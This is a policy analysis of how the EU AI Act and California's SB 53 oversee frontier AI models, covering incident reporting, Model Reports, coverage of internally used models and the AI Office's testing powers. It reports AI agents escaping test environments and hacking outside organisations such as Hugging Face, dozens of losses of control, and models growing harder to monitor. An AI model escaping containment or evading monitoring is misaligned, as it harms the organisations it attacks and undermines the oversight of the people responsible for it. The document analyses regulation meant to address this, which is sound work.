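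Under these rules, someone other than the developer reruns tests before the model's release, which SB 53 does not require. But the AI Office does not choose the evaluator or the questions, and it learns the answers from a report the developer commissioned.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and they apply even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The first report is due within:

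- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, by an outsider or by the model itself;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections.

The first report must identify the model, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company sends a final report with an analysis of the causes. SB 53 requires a short description and makes later amendments optional.

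Under the Code, developers must report a serious cyberattack even if nobody is hurt. California's law has an injury requirement, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face there. OpenAI announced its role in the attack on 21 July 2026, so if the Code covered the models involved, its first report was due no later than 26 July. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public and would send more information (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials did not say whether those briefings were formal incident reports.

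The Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. A company may have to update its Model Report because of them, and when it reports a serious incident, it must mention any pattern of near misses that seems connected to that incident. The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI counted may have included many near misses. Under the Code, the AI Office might have learned of these losses of control one by one, as a pattern, or only in the next Model Report, depending on how OpenAI classified each one.

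### A Model Report beside an SB 53 summary

The table compares the Model Report with the summary of risk from internal use that a large developer sends to Cal OES.

| | Model Report | SB 53 summary |
|---|---|---|
| When it is due | At release, then every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule |
| Risk | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk from internal use |
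| Test results | All that are relevant to systemic risk | Whatever the developer includes |
| Test methods and elicitation | Required | Not required |
| Transcripts | Five per relevant evaluation, more on request | Not required |
| Reasons for going ahead | Detailed, with the conditions under which they fail | Not required |
| Outside evaluations | Any available reports, or an explanation of why there were none | Not required |
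| Use in AI development | Past and expected use | Only if the developer's assessment covers it |
| Redactions | Only if national security laws require them | No rule |

California requires less in almost every row, but its reporting schedule does not depend on a model's release. A company that used a powerful model internally for nine months before selling it could have to send Cal OES three summaries before it had to send the AI Office a Model Report on that model. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, is a sample company framework that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. A company can therefore write one framework for both authorities, though the reports it sends them afterwards would still be very different.

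### What arrives automatically and what the AI Office must request

Much of the material that an official would need to check a Model Report stays with the company until someone asks for it.

| Sent without a request | Kept for the AI Office to request |
|---|---|
| Notification that a model has crossed the compute threshold | Detailed description of the model's architecture |
| Framework and its updates | Detailed description of evaluations and safety measures |
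| Model Report and its updates, with five transcripts per relevant evaluation | Further transcripts |
| Serious-incident reports | Records of key decisions, which would include the yearly review of the framework |

The company must keep the detailed descriptions for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and its incident records for at least five. It does not have to keep the records of its decisions in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, but it also lets the company assemble the file after it knows what officials are interested in.

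These requests start out as part of the Code, and a later section explains the AI Office's power to make them binding. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their description fits the Model Report reasonably well, because nearly all of its evidence comes from the company or from evaluators the company picked. However, the report must be very detailed, which makes a false one harder to write.

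### What is known about actual Model Reports

The AI Office must keep the reports confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports the AI Office has received or how complete they are. A system card may contain some of the same material. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, gave the number of hacking challenges and attempts, which a Model Report must also include.

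Early reports may well have been incomplete. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that signatories might need time to implement all of the Code's measures, and it could not fine anyone until August 2026.

The AI Office's questions since then offer some indirect evidence. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and one group of them concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models on the market. A complete Model Report should have covered security and external evaluations in some detail. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient. It is unclear whether those documents included Model Reports.

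By November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Signatories are already supposed to include information of that kind in the Model Report under the Code, which gives a less readable chain of thought as an example. The companies may have left this out, written too little, or written enough that officials wanted to know more.

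## Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company

No article of the EU AI Act states clearly whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses but does not sell. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, revised May 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle it.

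The question matters because a model can be available inside a company for months before its release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and in May 2026 METR estimated that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

### The texts that decide the question

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is a model plus the software that lets people use it or lets it act, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to companies that place a system on the EU market or "put it into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. The duties in the previous section, including the Model Report, apply to models, so on a plain reading a company takes them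 on when it makes a model available to others.

Three provisions narrow the Act further:

- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.
- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
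- Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

Recital 97 leaves unclear whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles but cannot use them to override those articles. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. It makes an exception for a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that the exception does not cover the most capable models, or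 only that such models get no special leniency once the Act applies to them.

The European Commission published its interpretation of the Act in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

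The recital describes when the duties do not apply. In this example, the Commission infers that in the remaining cases the company has placed its model on the market. That inference is natural but not necessary, because exempting some cases doesn't establish that the duties apply in every other case.

### A model still in training

Suppose the invented company from earlier sections starts a training run that will use 4 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell the model in the EU next spring. It already has a duty to notify the Commission about the model. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the computing power they will use before the main run begins, since they plan it in advance, so the notification can be due long before training ends.

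The guidelines also define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. The company must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that lifecycle. In a separate Q&A, the Commission acknowledged that some duties relate to the development stage, according to Lexis+, a legal research service.

The argument against coverage is that training is the kind of activity that Article 2(8) excludes. The Act also defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. While the model is in training, nobody has placed it on the market.

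These positions conflict less than they appear to. Pistillo separates the duties a company has before it releases a covered model from the question of whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company. If the company sells its model, it should be able to show that it assessed the risks during training. If it cancels the model before release, it never becomes the model's provider, and the Commission would have little basis for penalising a missing risk assessment. A company that never meant to sell the model could argue that it did not even have to notify the Commission.

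It is therefore fairly clear that training alone does not trigger the full set of duties, although a company that later releases the model can be held responsible for what it did during training. It is less clear what counts as "development". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, summarises Pistillo's argument as placing experiments, pre-training and later fine-tuning all outside the Act. His May 2026 version, however, leaves open whether Article 2(8) excludes all of these or only some.

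Companies also make it harder to distinguish testing from use when they use models before they finish training them. Anthropic deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its staff during late-stage training, according to the system card that Pistillo cites. Once engineers rely on a snapshot for their daily work, the company is no longer only testing it.

### An unreleased model that writes code for the next one

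The hardest case is when a company's engineers use an unreleased model as a coding agent to build the model's successor. This is probably also the most important case for AI R&D automation.

Pistillo's best argument for coverage begins with the tools and permissions a model needs before it can write and run code on the company's servers. To provide them, the company has to build the model into a system. A European Commission FAQ supports this by describing an AI agent as typically an AI system with a general-purpose model inside. When the company gives the agent to its engineers, it supplies a system for its own use and so puts it into service. Under recital 97, it has then also placed the model on the market, so the Act's duties for models apply.

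The company could invoke the exemption for internal processes by saying that its coding agent is a convenience, not something "essential" to any product. That is believable if the agent writes one line of code in 20 and engineers could easily do without it, but much less so if it writes most of the code and the company could not ship the next model on time without it. On this reading, the Act's reach would grow as a company automated more of its research, but the company would hold the figures showing how much it had automated. The Commission could also avoid the argument about what is essential by relying on the recital's statement about models with systemic risk.

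The Act could also cover internal models if "placing on the market" is read broadly. The Act's definition covers supplying a model for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

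In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an earlier study of internal deployment, Charlotte Stix and colleagues take "putting into service" to mean internal deployment and "placing on the market" to mean external deployment. They present this distinction as a reason to think the Act covers internal use. It supports that conclusion for AI systems, but for general-purpose models it supports the opposite, because Article 2(1) does not apply to a company that only puts a model into service. They describe the article as applying both terms to models, but it applies only "placing on the market" to them.

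The definition in Article 3(63) gives the company an even better argument. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. In ordinary English, that covers a model that helps engineers build the next model, so if the company has not yet placed it on the market, it would not be a general-purpose model under the Act at all. The Commission could reply that Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, so a model that also drafts the company's contracts would not qualify. It could also argue that putting the coding agent into service counts as placing the model on the market, so the exclusion no longer applies. But the word "sole" appears in the recital and not in the article, and the second reply assumes the point in dispute.

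The research exemption in Article 2(6) should help the company less, because a general-purpose model was not "specifically developed" for science. Recital 25 also separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which seems to include building a successor model to sell. The Act excludes product-oriented research only until the company puts the result into service or places it on the market.

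The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include scaling up a factory process. By analogy, he suggests the exemption could cover a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception, or one built to show how a network's internal computations work, but would not cover using a model to improve the company's training methods.

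Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. A company could also build a general-purpose model into a system designed only for research. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the company might argue that exempting the system is enough.

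The company could also argue that the Act doesn't apply because of where the model is used. By definition, putting into service requires use in the EU, and placing on the market requires the EU market. Neither clearly applies if all the engineers who use the agent work in California, but the argument for coverage is much stronger if 20 of them work in Dublin. For AI systems, the Act also applies when the output is used in the EU, so sending the agent's research results to Dublin might be enough. It is uncertain how courts would interpret these phrases, so a cautious company could bar its European staff from using the model and its results.

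Whether the Act covers models used only inside a company is therefore an open question. The Commission's case that it does is strongest if engineers in the EU depend on the model to produce something the company sells, and weak if a small American team uses the model for occasional help.

Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems built on specialised models but not those built on general-purpose ones, it would regulate the less capable technology and leave out the more dangerous one. This is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker reason to interpret it against its wording. He concedes that this outcome might also be consistent with legislators' decision to give general-purpose models lighter duties.

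### An internal version of a model already on sale

The Commission has its best argument that the Act covers an internal model when the company sells a model in the EU while its own engineers use a stronger version, or one that it has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of that model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), takes this to mean that the original provider's later work never creates a new model. Because the company has already placed that model on the market, it cannot use the exclusion for pre-market work. Its duty to assess systemic risk would continue to cover the version its engineers use.

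The rule is strict on the original provider. If the company used 3 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later used another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the result would still count as the same model. If a customer modified the model using more than 1 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original total, the guidelines would normally treat the customer as the provider of a new model.

The company might respond that a version trained with three times the compute is a different product in any ordinary sense. EU guidance on product rules partly supports this, since it says important changes to a product's performance may make it a new product. The guidelines cite that passage but apply it to customers who modify a model, not to the original developer. A court could reject that distinction between customers and developers.

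A company could also avoid the rule by training a new model from scratch. A new large pre-training run begins a new lifecycle, so an unreleased successor built this way would be treated like the coding agent above, however similar its architecture is to the old model's. The situation is less clear if a company keeps its largest model internal and sells only a smaller one distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate it. The guidelines cite distillation as a reason why it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the small model counts as later development of the large one, selling it would bring the large one under the Act. The guidelines do not state this explicitly, and a company would surely contest it.

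Even so, the Act probably covers ordinary fine-tuned versions of a model on sale in the EU, even if a company uses those versions only internally. This conclusion relies on the Commission's broad notion of a model and doesn't require internal use to count as a sale.

### An unreleased model that acts on outside systems

The attack on Hugging Face led to a public dispute over the Act's scope. On 14 October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Legal experts questioned whether it could do so.

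Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development, and said the Act's drafters had not envisaged this problem.

An anonymous Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

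The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but not why this law applies. The Act applies when a company supplies a model or system, and a company whose agents escape has not supplied them to anyone. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to the EU market, but a model can cause that harm without its developer having placed it on the market. The official's statement also leaves unclear when the Act would begin to apply. If it applies only once the agents escape, the company had no duty under the Act to build a secure test environment beforehand. It might then have to give the AI Office little more than an incident report.

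The Commission could find firmer support in Article 2(8), whose exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents attacking a real company are no longer in a simulation. OpenAI could answer that an accident does not fit the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data.

If the agents had exposed European customers' personal data, the Commission could also argue that the test fell under the guidelines' example of internal processes that affect people's rights. That argument seems strained, because the example fits a company screening job applicants much better.

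The lifecycle rule may be the best basis for applying the Act to OpenAI's test, because only one of the two models was unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the EU, then under the guidelines the version without safety classifiers was still the same model, and OpenAI already had to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. This argument avoids having to decide what an escape is, but it would not cover an attack carried out entirely by an unreleased model. In that case, Scannell's reading fits the text better than the official's.

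The Commission's questions go beyond what happened after the escapes. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had asked providers whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question concerns testing, the phase in which the official said the Commission would not enforce. Virkkunen has also defended the Act by saying that its rules cover the lifecycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The guidelines support her on models that are on sale, but it is disputed whether any lifecycle duty applies to models that never go on sale.

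### The same situations under SB 53

California's law avoids most of these arguments because it refers to internal use directly and does not depend on a sale.

| Situation | EU AI Act | SB 53, for a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model still in training | Notification if the company plans to sell the model; other duties depend on its later release | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, once the model passes 10^26 operations |
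| Unreleased model that writes code for the next one | Open | The same summary |
| Internal version of a model on sale in the EU | Probably covered | The same summary |
| Unreleased model that acts on outside systems | Disputed, and doubtful if no version is on sale | Incident report, but only if the event fits one of four narrow definitions |

SB 53 requires the hypothetical company to send Cal OES a summary, however brief, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its unreleased coding agent. Under the EU AI Act, the company might owe the AI Office a full Model Report, or nothing until the model goes on sale.

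## The AI Office's power to demand information and test models

When the EU AI Act covers a model, the AI Office can demand records the developer has not volunteered and can test the model. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By late November, the Commission had announced only requests for information.

The European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the official text of the powers. The table shows where each power falls on the four levels of checking, from receiving a statement to rerunning a test.

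| Article | Power | Level of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of scientists alerts the AI Office to a risk | None by itself, but an alert can lead officials to use the other powers |
| 91 | The Commission demands documents and answers | Second: compelled answers and records |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | Fourth: rerunning the test, with a little of the third (inspection) |
| 93 | The Commission orders safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model | None, since it acts on what officials have already found |
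| 101 | The Commission fines the provider | None, but it makes refusing the other demands expensive |

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel is a group of up to 60 independent experts who support the AI Office. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

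*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedures. An alert needs the support of a majority of members, or 31 on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and it can close the alert without taking any action. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it.

The panel must go through the AI Office to question a company. If its experts want to see test logs, the expert leading the task can ask the Office to demand them, but only with the backing of a third of the panel. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the lead expert and the members assigned to help may see the company's response.

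These rules make it easier for the panel to issue an alert about something already public, such as the attack on Hugging Face, than about something a company has not disclosed. Suppose one expert suspects that the invented company from earlier sections, whose model broke into 12 of 40 simulated networks, would have scored much higher with more attempts. She would need 20 members to support a request for the logs, and later 31 to support an alert. The panel must publish its members' names and interests, but the rules do not explicitly require it to publish alerts, so the public might not hear of one.

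Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken its duties under the Act (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. These businesses can test the model themselves, so their evidence does not come from the developer. But they can test only the version on sale, and they may be reluctant to report a supplier they depend on.

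### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation the Act already requires a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can have its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for what they send.

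The power to demand information beyond the documentation matters most for checking a score, because the AI Office could use it to learn about the invented company's run with ten attempts even if the documentation describes only the 30% result.

The article does not specify whether the Commission can make a company produce information that does not yet exist. If the company never ran the test with ten attempts, officials could ask it to run the test now, and the company could reply that a request for information covers only what it already knows. The request must also serve to assess compliance with the Act, so a company could contest questions about a model it believes the Act does not cover.

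Before sending a formal request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls its technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice". It says the Office would continue them after August and use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

Dialogue is quicker than a formal demand, and a company's engineers may speak more openly when a mistake cannot lead to a fine. The lack of a fine is also a weakness, because Article 101 penalises misleading answers to a request under Article 91 but does not mention ones given in a dialogue. If the invented company told officials in a meeting that 30% was its only result, they would be wise to ask again in a formal written request.

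### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance, if the answers to its requests for information were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from one of the most capable models. Investigating systemic risks does not require a prior request for information or an alert from the scientific panel, though the article mentions such alerts as a reason to investigate. The Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its consent.

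The Act lets the Commission request access through APIs (interfaces that let software send a model prompts and receive its answers) or other technical means, including source code. It left unclear how much access a company would have to give. The Commission settled most of this question on 20 July 2026 in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had asked in April for "significant improvements" to the draft.

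Under these rules, the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access the company's employees have, and for more if the evaluation requires it.

With that access, officials could rerun the invented company's test on a version of the model without its refusal training, giving it ten attempts at each of 40 new networks. The Commission's decision can set a minimum speed, so the company could not stretch the 400 runs over months. The company must also ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

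The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could copy the 40 networks and train its next model on them, making the test useless the second time. But switching off the logs could be dangerous in a hacking test. OpenAI's agents escaped from one, and a company that cannot see what a model is doing is less likely to notice an escape. The rules allow the Commission to disable logging only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. In a hacking test, the Commission would need to leave some monitoring on or watch the agents itself.

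The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate the choice, because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working for the companies that make them. The rules do not automatically exclude an expert with such a contract, and a company can object to the Commission's choice.

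### Why officials cannot interview the engineer

None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices or question its staff about a model, so the EU's powers over models largely exclude the third level of checking.

Employee-level access partly makes up for this. An official with an engineer's account might notice that the company's staff use the May version of the model, while the reported score is for the March snapshot. But she could not make the engineer who ran the test explain why the company left out the ten-attempt result. She could ask the company in a formal request, but its lawyers would write the answer.

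The AI Office has stronger powers over some AI systems, the products built on models. According to Mondaq, if the same company makes both the model and the system, officials investigating the system can inspect the company's premises and interview people there. Officials investigating the invented company's chatbot could therefore enter its offices, but their interviews would have to concern the subject of that investigation. The company would surely object if they asked about the hacking scores of an unreleased model.

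### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate. The word sounds mild, but a company that does not comply can be fined. The Commission can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative by foreign providers;
- put safeguards in place, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
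- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. If the invented company had never done a proper risk assessment, the Commission could fine it, but the article does not clearly let the Commission order the company to do one. The Commission would have to evaluate the model before ordering better safeguards. The text does not require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model withdrawn from the market, although a court would presumably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

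Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model would have no effect if only the company's own staff use it. An order to add safeguards could change how engineers use such a model, but only if the Act covers it, which is uncertain (see the previous section).

A company can try to avoid an order by offering its own safeguards during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen any formal proceedings it closed on that basis if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

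The Commission's quickest power, which appears only in its procedural rules, is to order interim measures based on a preliminary finding that a company has broken the Act. It can do this when a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The AI Office might struggle to impose interim measures in time, because a Model Report can arrive as late as the day of release. A company could also challenge the power to impose them, because the Act doesn't mention interim measures in the articles that authorise the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines.

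### What a refusal costs

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's relevant rules, ignores a request for information or answers it incorrectly, fails to take a measure under Article 93, or withholds access to a model.

The maximum fine for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed sum of €15 million is higher than the percentage-based one, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of its annual turnover.

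If a company refuses to hand over its logs or its model, officials cannot seize them, but they can fine the company, and the Commission could try to restrict the model's sale. Proving a refusal should be fairly easy, since the only question is whether the company provided access by the deadline. But the maximum fine for refusing is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. A company might decide to pay the fine and keep its logs if they contained evidence that could lead to something much worse, such as a large lawsuit.

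EU regulators often deal with this problem through periodic penalty payments, which grow until the company complies. Article 101 mentions these payments in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but does not specify when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. A company could therefore argue that the Commission can impose only ordinary fines.

Fines will also be slow. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can see the documents behind the findings. It can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years.

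### Who may see the evidence

Article 78 of the Act imposes confidentiality duties on the Commission, and the Commission's procedural rules extend them to the experts it appoints. Experts must commit to suitable security measures before seeing a model's weights or a company's test results, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect them.

In fine proceedings, the Commission must not disclose business secrets except as the rules allow. It can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version of the document. If the company does not do so, the Commission can treat the document as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but it must first give the company a chance to object.

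These rules also protect the accused company, which could discourage people from helping the Commission. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions, though they may not pass it on to the company. Anyone who volunteers a document for the proceedings is taken to accept this. A former engineer who sent in the logs of the ten-attempt run would have to expect the company's lawyers to read them, and the logs might identify her even without her name. The Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm to the person who supplied it, but only in exceptional circumstances.

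### The requests of August and November 2026

The AI Office made its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. They included the questions on security, external evaluations and monitoring described earlier. Mondaq reports that a second set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal dialogues. These concerned copyright and transparency rather than dangerous capabilities.

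The Commission did not initially name the recipients. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In opening remarks to the scientific panel on 9 October, she said the requests covered providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports.

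Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had answered the security questions by early November and that the AI Office was analysing their replies (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). On 6 November, the Office had sent only OpenAI and Anthropic the further questions about their incidents, including which models had caused them.

Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked complete information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

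How much a formal request can reveal depends on which of her two explanations applies. If a company knew about an incident and did not report it, a request backed by the threat of a fine may get the company to disclose it. If the company never noticed that its agents had escaped, it will answer a request honestly and still leave the incident out. Officials could learn more in that case by asking how the company monitors its agents and requesting a sample of the logs to search themselves.

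It is also unclear whether the November questions were formal requests under Article 91. Virkkunen called them "more questions". If they were informal, the Commission could not fine OpenAI or Anthropic under that article for an incomplete answer. This could matter because the public does not know whether OpenAI gave the Commission the same count of more than 80 losses of control that it gave California's Attorney General.

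In October, Euronews had already described the Commission as investigating both companies. But in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts by requesting information and that it could also open investigations, which suggests that it had not yet formally opened one. On 24 November, Uuk described the Commission as still gathering information about incidents. The civil society groups whose open letter he summarises want it to go further if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

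### Access to Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber

In spring 2026, before its powers took effect, the Commission had to negotiate for access to two models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had not agreed to give access to its model Mythos after "four to five meetings" with the Commission, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

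Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described the exchanges with Anthropic as good, but said it was too early to speculate about access to Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, he did not answer directly. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested it, although no British law gives the institute the right to.

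The Decoder concluded that EU regulators depended on AI companies to volunteer access. Asked about the models, Regnier said the situation showed that the EU had been right to pass its laws, including the AI Act. He welcomed OpenAI's offer and called the same result with Anthropic an ideal outcome.

The critics were right about the spring, when the Commission could not compel either company. Since August, a company that refuses access to a model covered by the Act risks a large fine, so the Commission depends less on goodwill. It still needs goodwill in dialogues, which it prefers to formal demands, and for models that may fall outside the Act. Nobody will know how much difference the new power makes until the Commission demands access to a model against a developer's wishes.

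The British institute's access suggests that the law was not the only obstacle to the Commission getting access. A developer has more reason to share a dangerous model with a regulator that can keep it secure and produce useful findings about it. When OpenAI made its offer, the Commission had not decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department would receive access. A journalist asked how the Commission would keep a model from falling into the wrong hands, and Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

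### Whether the AI Office can run the tests

The European Commission says the AI Office prepared for August by establishing "the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. The statement gives no figures for staff, budget or computing power, and does not mention a secure environment where the Office could test a dangerous model itself.

The resources the Office needs depend on where it runs the tests. If it took a copy of a model's weights, it would need enough hardware to run the model. It would also need enough security to keep out foreign intelligence services, because the theft of the weights from the Commission could do more harm than the risk the Office was investigating.

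The procedural rules allow a cheaper method, in which officials use the model on the company's own servers. Officials would still need people who can build 40 realistic networks and read transcripts of 400 attempts, some perhaps many hours long. They could hire outside experts for much of that work. But they would have to trust that the company was running the model they had asked for, with its full abilities, and checking that would take staff who understand the company's systems nearly as well as its own engineers do.

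## How both laws treat a company's figures on AI doing its AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Officials could rerun a hacking test on new networks, but they could not check this figure that way, because it describes how people and software worked inside one company, and the evidence is in that company's messages and documents. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act explicitly requires such a figure, so whether a regulator receives it depends largely on what the company uses it for.

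### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measurements: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The 26% figure comes from the first, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

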